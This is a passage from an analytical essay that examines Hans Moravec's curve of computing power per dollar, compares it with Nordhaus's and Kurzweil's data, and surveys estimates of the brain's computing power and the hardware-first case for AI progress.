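The top line estimates how much information each operation handles. (A word is the group of bits that a processor handles at once.) The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Doubling the memory adds only 1 to the top line, so the rating depends mainly on the speed of arithmetic. For recent machines, Moravec used benchmarks (standard test programs) and found that their results usually agreed to within a factor of two.

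| Machine | Year | Price in 1997 dollars | MIPS | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand | 1892 | 142,000 | 1.2 × 10^−8 | 8.4 × 10^−11 |
| Millionaire (mechanical) | 1900 | 187,000 | 1.3 × 10^−8 | 7.1 × 10^−11 |
| Zuse-2 (relays) | 1939 | 113,000 | 4.2 × 10^−7 | 3.8 × 10^−9 |
| ENIAC (vacuum tubes) | 1946 | 4.3 million | 0.0029 | 6.7 × 10^−7 |
| IBM 7090 (transistors) | 1959 | 14 million | 0.33 | 2.3 × 10^−5 |
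| TRS-80 Model III (microprocessor) | 1980 | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gateway G6-200 (microprocessor) | 1997 | 2,950 | 350 | 119 |

Moravec seems to have counted many years of wages in his price for calculation by hand, which is $8,500 before adjustment for inflation. That is about 20 years' pay for a clerk earning the $8 a week that an adding-machine company quoted in 1909. He probably added an operator's wages to the prices of the early machines too. His price for the Millionaire is $12,000 in 1900, but Office Museum, a site on the history of office equipment, lists it at $400 in 1906. At $400, the Millionaire would provide 30 times as much computing per dollar as at Moravec's price, and over half as much as the Zuse-2 of 1939. A fair comparison would also remove operators' wages from the other rows, so the early part of the curve depends heavily on how one treats wages.

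The data are also unevenly spread. Only a dozen machines date from before 1940, including Charles Babbage's unfinished Analytical Engine, while about a third of the rows are for 1987 to 1994. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) credits a computer architecture class at New York University with the data for those years.

### A curve that bends upward

Moravec reported a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 (ten doublings, or one every four years) and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980 (20 doublings, or one every two years). In *Power and Presence* (1998), he put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s.

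Moravec's table does not support the first of these gains. Computing per dollar rose only 53-fold from the Millionaire to the Zuse-2, doubling about every seven years. His caption refers to the speed of calculation, but the fastest machine of 1939 was only about 170 times faster than a person. Jim Gray's *What Next?* (1999) also gives a doubling time of seven years before transistors. The millionfold gain is, if anything, an underestimate, since computing per dollar rose about five millionfold from the Zuse-2 to the TRS-80, doubling every 22 months.

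The table gives little support for the final drop in doubling time from 18 months to 12. The most computing per dollar on sale rose from 0.02 MIPS per $1,000 in 1980 to 3.5 in 1990 and 119 in 1997, doubling about every 16 months in both periods.

An upward bend on a logarithmic scale means that the doubling time is getting shorter, which greatly affects forecasts. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, is about 840,000 times what $1,000 bought in 1997, or 19.7 doublings.

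| Doubling time after 1997 | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 39 | 2036 |
| 18 months | 30 | 2027 |
| 12 months | 20 | 2017 |
| 12 months, falling by 6 months per decade | 13 | 2010 |

The last row continues the change that Moravec described. After t years, the doubling time is 1 − t/20 years, and the number of doublings so far is

−20 · ln(1 − t/20)

which becomes infinite when t reaches 20. By 2017, $1,000 would buy unlimited computing power. The bend cannot continue in this way for long, and Moravec did not rely on it. His forecast of the 2020s needs a doubling time nearer 18 months than 12.

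Some statistical evidence supports a bend. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six long series on storage, communication and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century, and could reject steady exponential growth in all six. But they used data gathered by Koh and Magee, whose computing figures come largely from Moravec, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). A single jump in the growth rate would also make a steady exponential fit badly, even if the rate were constant before and after it.

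### Nordhaus's series

Nordhaus's 2007 study is the most thorough check on Moravec's curve. An earlier version took much of its data from Moravec, but for the 2007 study Nordhaus used US Army manuals, later compilations of computer performance, and historical records of early calculators. The data are therefore largely independent of Moravec's, although some ratings use his formula.

Nordhaus compared the speed of 253 devices with that of hand calculation, which he set at one. He defined that speed as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. He compared the earliest machines by their addition times and later ones by formulas like Moravec's and then by benchmarks, linking each measure to the next. His costs include interest, depreciation and running costs.

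Linking so many measures could have introduced a large error. As a check, Nordhaus had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took 315 seconds and 60 seconds respectively. Moravec's formula, applied to these times, gave a speed 4.7 × 10^11 times that of hand calculation, close to the 4.1 × 10^11 in Nordhaus's index. The agreement is reassuring for arithmetic, but the check didn't test anything else that computers do.

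The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the decline coming after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold from skilled clerks to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, and using a statistical model, he found no significant trend in cost before 1945. The most likely date for the break in the trend is 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

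He estimated a separate rate for each decade after the break. The rates are continuous, so the doubling time in months is 12 · ln 2 divided by the rate.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (continuous rate) | Nordhaus's doubling time | Moravec's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months | 24 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months | 24 months |
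| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months | 24, then 18 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months | 18, then 12 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months | 12 months |

If the years after the war are divided into only two periods, Nordhaus's results look much like Moravec's. Growth was 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year afterwards, with doubling times of 22 and 13 months. The rates by decade show that progress slowed for 30 years, sped up sharply after 1985, and then slowed again, rather than accelerating steadily. Growth averaged 48% a year from 1975 to 1995, hardly more than in the first decade after the war. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period, and a simpler comparison of typical machines placed it somewhat earlier.

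The upward bend in Moravec's graph therefore seems to come mostly from two developments, the arrival of electronic computers in the 1940s and the rapid progress after 1985. Neither gives much reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In 1999 the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made a much broader claim, the "law of accelerating returns". Wikiwand's *Accelerating change* describes it as the claim that the rate of change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. Under this law, when one technology approaches a barrier, a new one takes over. Kurzweil counted five such "paradigms" in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On this view, Moore's law is only the latest part of a longer trend, and the end of Moore's law would not matter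 much.

Kurzweil's graph resembles Moravec's partly because it uses the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's list of processors and Moravec's 1988 book.

In *Moore's Law over 125 years* (steve.blog, 2023), the investor Steve Jurvetson argues, like Denning and Lewis, that computation keeps growing exponentially because a new technology takes over as each S-shaped curve flattens. If technologies arrive at equal intervals, exponential growth requires each to have a limit higher than the last by about the same factor. Kurzweil's acceleration requires the intervals to get shorter or the factors to get larger.

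The intervals between new computing technologies have become longer. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers span 5 years, vacuum tubes 19 and transistors 23. Microprocessors date from 1971 and are still in use 55 years later. Nordhaus notes that the enormous gains of the three decades before 2007 came from improving one technology, chips descended from Intel's first processor, whose basic design dates from 1946.

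There have also been too few changes of technology to establish a law, and the gains they brought varied widely. In Moravec's table, ENIAC provides about 730 times as much computing per dollar as a Bell Laboratories relay computer from the same year, 1946. The change to transistors brought a much smaller gain. Computing per dollar rose 4.4-fold from IBM's 704, a vacuum-tube machine of 1955, to the transistorised 7090 of 1959, doubling every 22 or 23 months. Kurzweil needs only that a new technology keep the trend going, which transistors did, but two or three successes since the war are not much evidence that the next change will come in time.

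Jurvetson also argues that the world wars and the Great Depression did not meaningfully change the long-term trend. But the largest change in Nordhaus's series came in the middle of the Second World War, when governments were paying for machines such as Colossus, which Britain built to break codes. Extending the pre-war trend would have missed almost all the progress that followed.

The selection of machines makes the trend look smoother than it was. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) defines long-term progress by the trend among record-breaking products, and a record can never get worse. Moravec included many machines that broke no records, but the kinds of machine in his table changed over time. Within single product lines, computing per dollar doubled every 25 months for Digital's VAX computers (1977 to 1986), every 22 months for Sun's workstations (1980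 to 1987) and every 34 months for Cray's supercomputers (1976 to 1985). Each figure is based on only two machines, but all three doubling times are longer than the 18 months that Moravec gave for the 1980s. The overall curve rose faster partly because people began to buy cheap home computers.

Another objection is that the machines did different jobs. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, warned that MIPS depend heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design, and expected comparisons to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. Surf Wiki lists results for one 2007 Intel processor that range from 9.7 to 2,403 million benchmark instructions per second, depending on the programming language. An error of that size could invalidate a comparison between two machines, but it is small relative to a gain of several trillionfold. Nordhaus thought the change in tasks made his estimates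 too low, if anything, because no amount of money could have bought a flight simulation in 1900.

Growth over a decade depends more on the choice of test. From 1992 to 2002, computing power per dollar rose 62% a year on Nordhaus's index, a doubling time of 13 months, and 52% a year on a benchmark based on ordinary PC programs, a doubling time of 16 months.

Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* questions whether the evidence supports the popular versions of the law. The economist Arnold Kling summarises Tuomi's finding as a doubling time closer to three years, and notes how much this matters for forecasts like Kurzweil's. US government price indexes give a similarly slow rate. Nordhaus reports that they showed computer prices falling by about 19% to 23% a year after inflation between 1969 and 2004, so that prices halved every three to four years. He explains the gap between these indexes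 and the faster fall in the cost of calculation by noting that the indexes are based on parts, and that much of a computer's price pays for other things. In late 2005, for example, the processor in an $809 Dell computer cost $218. The slower rate is reasonable for what a buyer gets from a whole computer, but it understates how quickly calculation became cheaper.

Kurzweil's law also lacks a mechanism that would guarantee a successor technology. IBM invested heavily in computers built from superconducting switches, which have no electrical resistance when very cold. *Cold numbers* (2019) argues that this was a rational bet, because manufacturers could make the switches with the same lithography as ordinary chips and expect them to improve at least as quickly, but IBM abandoned them. In 1998 Moravec expected chips to include a growing number of "quantum interference" components within about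 a decade, which would switch using the wave behaviour of electrons. He thought they might speed up progress further, but they never replaced ordinary transistors. These failures did not stop progress, because silicon improved for longer than many people had expected. They do show that a promising laboratory technology may not be ready when industry needs it.

### Ordinary computers since 1997

Rapid progress continued for more than a decade after Moravec's paper. AI Impacts compared several long-term series and found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 3.5 to 4 years in the 1990s and 2000s, or doubled every 13 to 14 months. In one series, which Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended to 2014, it grew 77% a year from 2000, about as fast as in the 1990s. The doubling time had therefore stopped getting shorter.

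Progress then slowed sharply. AI Impacts estimated from data for about 2011 to 2017 that computing power per dollar, at the lowest prices, was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that costs were still falling rapidly but that the decline had begun to slow only in the mid-2010s. They may date the slowdown later because their series takes account of new types of chip and of cloud computing, in which customers rent machines over the internet.

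In the series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended, $1,000 bought about 630,000 MIPS in 2014. If computing per dollar has since doubled every three to five years, a rough estimate for 2026 is 3 million to 10 million MIPS per $1,000. That is 28,000 to 85,000 times the last value in Moravec's table, which implies an average doubling time of 21 to 24 months since that entry.

An actual computer gives a lower figure. The eight-core laptop from the comparison with Amdahl's memory rule provides 80,000 MIPS. If it costs $1,000 and prices in general have doubled since 1997, it provides about 1,300 times as much computing per dollar as the 1997 Gateway, so computing per dollar has doubled every 33 months on average. The laptop might score several times higher on benchmarks than a simple count of instructions suggests, but even a fivefold increase would shorten the average doubling time only to 27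 months. The 2014 figure also probably covers the processor alone, while the laptop's price includes a screen, a battery and storage.

If computing per dollar had doubled every year from 1997, it would have grown by a factor of about 540 million by 2026, thousands of times more than the highest of these estimates. The price-performance of AI accelerators has also grown more slowly than that, doubling roughly every 2.5 years. The two-year doubling time that Moravec gave for the decades after the war would have been a better guide than either of his faster post-war rates.

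## Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

Moravec estimated that a machine would need 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, to match a person. He needed this figure to predict from his curve of computing per dollar when machines would reach that level. He reached it by finding a part of the nervous system whose work robots could already do, and scaling up the computing power that work required to the whole brain.

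### From the retina to the brain

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, and about a million of them, the ganglion cells, send signals to the brain through the optic nerve. Moravec treated each ganglion cell as a detector that reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, ten times a second. In his experience, a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so

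1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which is too few to simulate a neuron. The estimate is for programs that do the job of whole groups of neurons, just as a vision program can find an edge without representing any of the cells in the eye that detect it.

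The same arithmetic gives a retinal neuron only 10 instructions per second. Moravec's method therefore assumes that an average neuron in the brain does 100 times as much work as one in the retina.

### The chess check

Moravec tested his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the closeness of the chess match as support for his estimate.

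The support is weak because nobody has measured this efficiency. If the brain's computing power were 10 million MIPS, Kasparov would have to use 30% of it on chess, and if it were a billion MIPS, 0.3%. Neither figure is absurd, so the match could not have revealed a tenfold error in either direction. Moravec added in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that "hardly anyone else" could manage 1/30, so the figure also depends on the player.

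Deep Blue's speed also reflects its method, a search through enormous numbers of moves, more than the amount of computing chess requires. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes a remark by another researcher, Paul Christiano, that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes finds this plausible, since a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can do it, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Moravec's conversion equates a bee's million neurons with 1,000 MIPS. If Christiano is right, Kasparov's efficiency was below 1/100,000, and we can learn almost nothing about the brain from the comparison with chess.

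### From 10^12 to 10^14

Moravec raised his estimate twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalled that in the early 1970s he had estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with switching in computer circuits, and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. Other AI researchers thought this horribly pessimistic, because their computers performed a million per second.

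In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation from the retina. He estimated that the retina performs 10^9 operations per second, the same figure he gave later, in 1998, but scaled it up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 for the brain. For his next book, in the 1990s, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This gave 10^14.

The second increase came entirely from the multiplier. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, give a ratio of 1,000. Using that as the multiplier would have given the same 10^12 as in the 1970s. Moravec's earlier 10^13 implies a ratio of 10,000, so he must have used different counts.

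### Is volume the right multiplier?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to be compared by volume, and preferred to compare their numbers of neurons. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small. But this multiplier is smaller than Moravec's, so it implies that the estimate was too large. In his reply, Moravec defended the use of volume. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one twice their size, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells.

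The size of the retina is uncertain. A later version of Moravec's calculation, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, puts the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier. Another published figure for the retina is 0.4 grams, which makes the brain less than 4,000 times heavier. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith collected the alternatives in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

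| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Operations per second, from Moravec's 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to a million times | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Moravec's multiplier of 100,000 is at the top of the range based on volume and the bottom of the range based on synapses. Synapses are arguably the better basis, since much of the brain's signalling happens there and brain neurons have far more of them than retinal neurons do. The multiplier is therefore defensible, though Moravec's argument from volume does not establish it.

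### What the vision programs left out

The retina detects edges and motion, but Carlsmith notes that it also adapts to changes in brightness, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) reports about 40 types of ganglion cell. Some respond to texture, some to an approaching surface, and some to an object that moves differently from its background.

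This variety need not take much computation. In the model that Meister describes, each cell between the light receptors and the ganglion cells takes a weighted sum of the light from a small area over a short time, with a different weight for each point and moment. It applies a simple nonlinear step to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on the result. A ganglion cell then takes a weighted sum of these results. Different weights produce nearly all the known kinds of detector.

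As a rough estimate, such a model needs one multiplication per synapse at each update. Carlsmith cites one estimate that the retina has about a billion synapses. The model therefore needs about 10^10 operations per second at 12 updates a second, and about 10^11 at 100 updates a second. Moravec's figure for the retina would then be 10 to 100 times too low.

Neural networks trained to predict the signals of real ganglion cells need far more computing power. Carlsmith examined two, which implied 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole human retina. Scaling these figures up to the brain by the ratios in the table gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He gave these results little weight, partly because he was unsure how much of a network many cells could share. He also pointed out that image classifiers process larger pictures, in colour, and recognise objects in them, using about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures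 a second. Scaling such a classifier up to Moravec's million points would take about 20 times as much computing power, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, still at least 50 times less than the retina models need.

Recent work has not settled how complex a retina program must be. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, are less confident than Meister and report that simple models fail on natural scenes, and that moving scenes seem to need networks of at least three layers. A network can also predict the retina's output correctly using a different mechanism from the retina's. One network correctly predicted the response to a missing flash and suggested a mechanism for it, but later work traced the response to a different type of cell. The size of a successful network is therefore poor evidence of how much computing the retina does.

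The data are also narrow. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) still used salamander recordings, the same ones used for one of the networks Carlsmith had examined five years earlier.

### Is the retina typical of the brain?

Sandberg's more serious objection was that the retina is highly optimised, repetitive and flat, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. Moravec conceded that the retina is "untypical" and said he would have used another structure if he had known of programs that did that structure's work. He thought his estimate could be too high, because the retina may have evolved to hold an unusual amount of computation, given how much vision matters and how thin the tissue has to be. He thought it could also be too low, because the rest of the brain does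 not have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

Learning is probably the biggest difference between the retina and the cortex. The retina adjusts to its surroundings, but it changes much less with experience. It also has fewer connections per neuron and fewer loops that feed signals back. A program that reproduces a fixed set of detectors doesn't include the computing needed to acquire new ones, so the retina is not a basis for estimating how much computing learning adds.

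On the other hand, the retina is a complex circuit. Meister notes that it has more than 100 cell types and most of the brain's known chemical messengers. He thinks scientists have succeeded in studying it mainly because they can conveniently keep it working in a dish, shine any pattern on its input and record its output. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to estimating the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina.

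### Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what people can do.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a maximum.
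- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain.

He relied mostly on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That is 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. He allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each, enough to cover some complications at the synapse and several models of learning, so

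(10^13 to 10^15) × (1 to 100) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Models of what makes each neuron fire require computing power in the same range. He judged that the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread through the tissue, would add little, because most are slower or reach whole groups of cells at once.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive.

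Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, his central figure is ten times Moravec's. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of what would be enough, and a better program might need much less. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

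The main argument for a higher number is that Moravec counted spikes. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One neural network that imitates a detailed model of a single cortical neuron uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. Meister offers some evidence that such detail may not be needed. Parts of a retinal neuron can compute separately, yet a model that treats each neuron as a single point explains most of what the retina does.

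Carlsmith also tried the mechanistic method on a chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock speed of about 10^9 steps per second. Someone who did not understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per step would estimate its computing power at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the actual figure of about 10^14. The example shows how far off a count of components can be when nobody knows which of their activities matter, although the brain is not built like a V100.

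### Counting messages instead of operations

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, comes from a test in which a supercomputer follows the links of a large random network. In the brain, the nearest equivalent is a spike crossing a synapse:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × (0.1 to 2) spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS

The fastest supercomputer on this test in 2014 managed 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the range.

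AI Impacts presented this estimate as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation. It is independent of Moravec's extrapolation from the retina, but it multiplies the same two quantities as Carlsmith's mechanistic method, so their results are bound to agree closely.

In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts converts the result to between 0.9 × 10^16 and 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s by assuming that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a handful of supercomputers. This step is hard to justify because computers' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their speed at moving data, so newer machines would give a higher FLOP/s figure for the same brain.

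### Much lower and much higher figures

Byrnes argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit for a machine with the abilities of a great scientist. He starts from Carlsmith's method but prefers the lower figures for synapses and firing rates, and allows one FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then expects the requirement to be perhaps a hundred times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a computer instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out. He admits that he does not justify the size of this factor.

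Old video games show how much computing power an imperfect imitation can save. Byrnes describes a programmer who needed a 3 GHz computer to imitate a Super Nintendo perfectly, about 1,000 times the console's own clock speed of roughly 3 MHz. In the 1990s, imperfect imitations had played the same games on 25 MHz computers, about eight times the console's clock speed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, goes much further, suggesting that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence on an Intel 286, a processor from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually do so on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knew of no written argument for this. He doubts the 286 claim because a few operations on every pixel of a live video would exceed the chip's speed, and its 16 megabytes of addressable memory seem too little to hold what a person knows.

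Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy use. If so, a program that matched it with vastly less computing would be surprising. But low energy use per operation does not show that all the operations are necessary. Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre uses energy to carry a signal from one place to another, which involves no computation. By Cannell's estimate, the difficulty is also memory rather than speed, since a single GPU of 2021 was fast enough for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory it needed.

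Estimates for emulation, which means copying the brain's mechanisms in detail, are at the other extreme. A 2008 study by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which AI Impacts summarises, gives 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of their electrical behaviour and 10^25 for one that includes their chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the study's full range as 10^15 to 10^30. These figures don't contradict Moravec's, because he was estimating the computing power needed to do the brain's work by any efficient method.

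Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly reuse older ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it to about 3 × 10^16 because it considers the brain unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a convention, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question "has no canonical answer".

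*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a more original and much higher estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But it assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With the average firing rates that Carlsmith used, the same calculation gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

### How far an error moves the date

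If computing per dollar doubles every T years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor E moves the forecast date by

T × log₂(E)

A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings. The last column of the table covers the whole of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

| Doubling time | Tenfold error | Hundredfold error | 10,000-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
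| 18 months | 5.0 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| 30 months | 8.3 years | 17 years | 33 years |
| 5 years | 17 years | 33 years | 66 years |

The faster computing per dollar grows, the less an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the forecast date. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an invented character named Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. That is right if computing per dollar doubles every year. At the 30-month doubling time of AI accelerators, the same errors would shift the date by 17 years, and replacing Moravec's 10^14 with Carlsmith's 10^15 would delay it by eight.

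An error in the assumed growth rate can change Moravec's projected date more than an error in his estimate of the brain's computing power. His projection required 19.7 doublings after 1997, so a doubling time of 24 months instead of 18 would delay the date by about ten years. At the 18-month rate, a tenfold underestimate of the brain's computing power would delay it by about five.

These delays apply to a fixed budget, such as Moravec's $1,000. A developer who spends ten times as much can make up for a tenfold error at once. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, about $10,000 bought a V100 with 10^14 FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for about $1 billion. The richest buyers could therefore already afford any speed in Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Nvidia's H100, a single accelerator, has since reached about 10^15 FLOP/s, his central estimate, but it has far too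 little memory to match the brain's synapses.

All of these estimates are for running a finished program. Training one takes far more computing. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

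## Moravec's forecasts of intelligent machines and how they turned out

Moravec's cost curve and his estimate of the brain's computing power together give a date when cheap hardware would match the brain. To predict when machines would be intelligent, he also had to assume that AI programs improve as quickly as researchers get faster computers, which he argued from the 1970s onwards.

### The case for hardware first

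In the 1970s Moravec was at Stanford, trying to get a computer to see well enough to steer a vehicle. He used a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that human vision carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million points. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. A second estimate, based on how often 40 billion neurons could switch on or off, also gave a gap of about a million.

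Moravec compared AI with flight. When engines were weak and heavy, designers struggled to find a wing good enough to lift an aircraft. With enough power, almost any shape will fly, and engineers can then improve it by experiment. Faster computers would likewise let AI researchers run clumsy programs, compare them and refine the best.

By 1998 Moravec could support this with thirty years of work on computer vision.

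| Speed | What a vision program could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Early real-time programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Guided bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the surroundings coarsely in three dimensions | Several programs, including Moravec's |
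| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is an extrapolation, since an hour's work at 10 MIPS would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS. The other levels are approximate too. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec reports that in 1995 a Navlab vehicle with a 25-MIPS laptop drove itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States. That is a quarter of the speed listed in the table.

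The thesis also explained why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because budgets per researcher fell as fast as prices. According to Moravec, AI laboratories used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 they had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so speeds rose, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs soon began to read print, recognise speech and drive. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

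Chess is the best comparison because computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess programmers throughout the thirty years. Chess programs kept improving while most of AI stalled. But chess also has simple rules and a clear measure of success, so faster hardware was not the only difference.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked favourable fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these fields obviously needed fast machines, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Progress in the first group does not show that the second would also advance with faster hardware. Wlodzislaw Duch, commenting on the same paper, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had boasted of its machines' logical inferences per second but produced little.

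Hanson also asked whether Moravec would sack most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model, which assumed that a workstation provides 100 MIPS, prices halve every year and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Under these assumptions, 1,000 researchers with workstations would have enough power in year 20, and ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, thereby conceding that hardware determines the rate of progress only while enough people are experimenting.

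### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was missing ideas. Moravec recalled him joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

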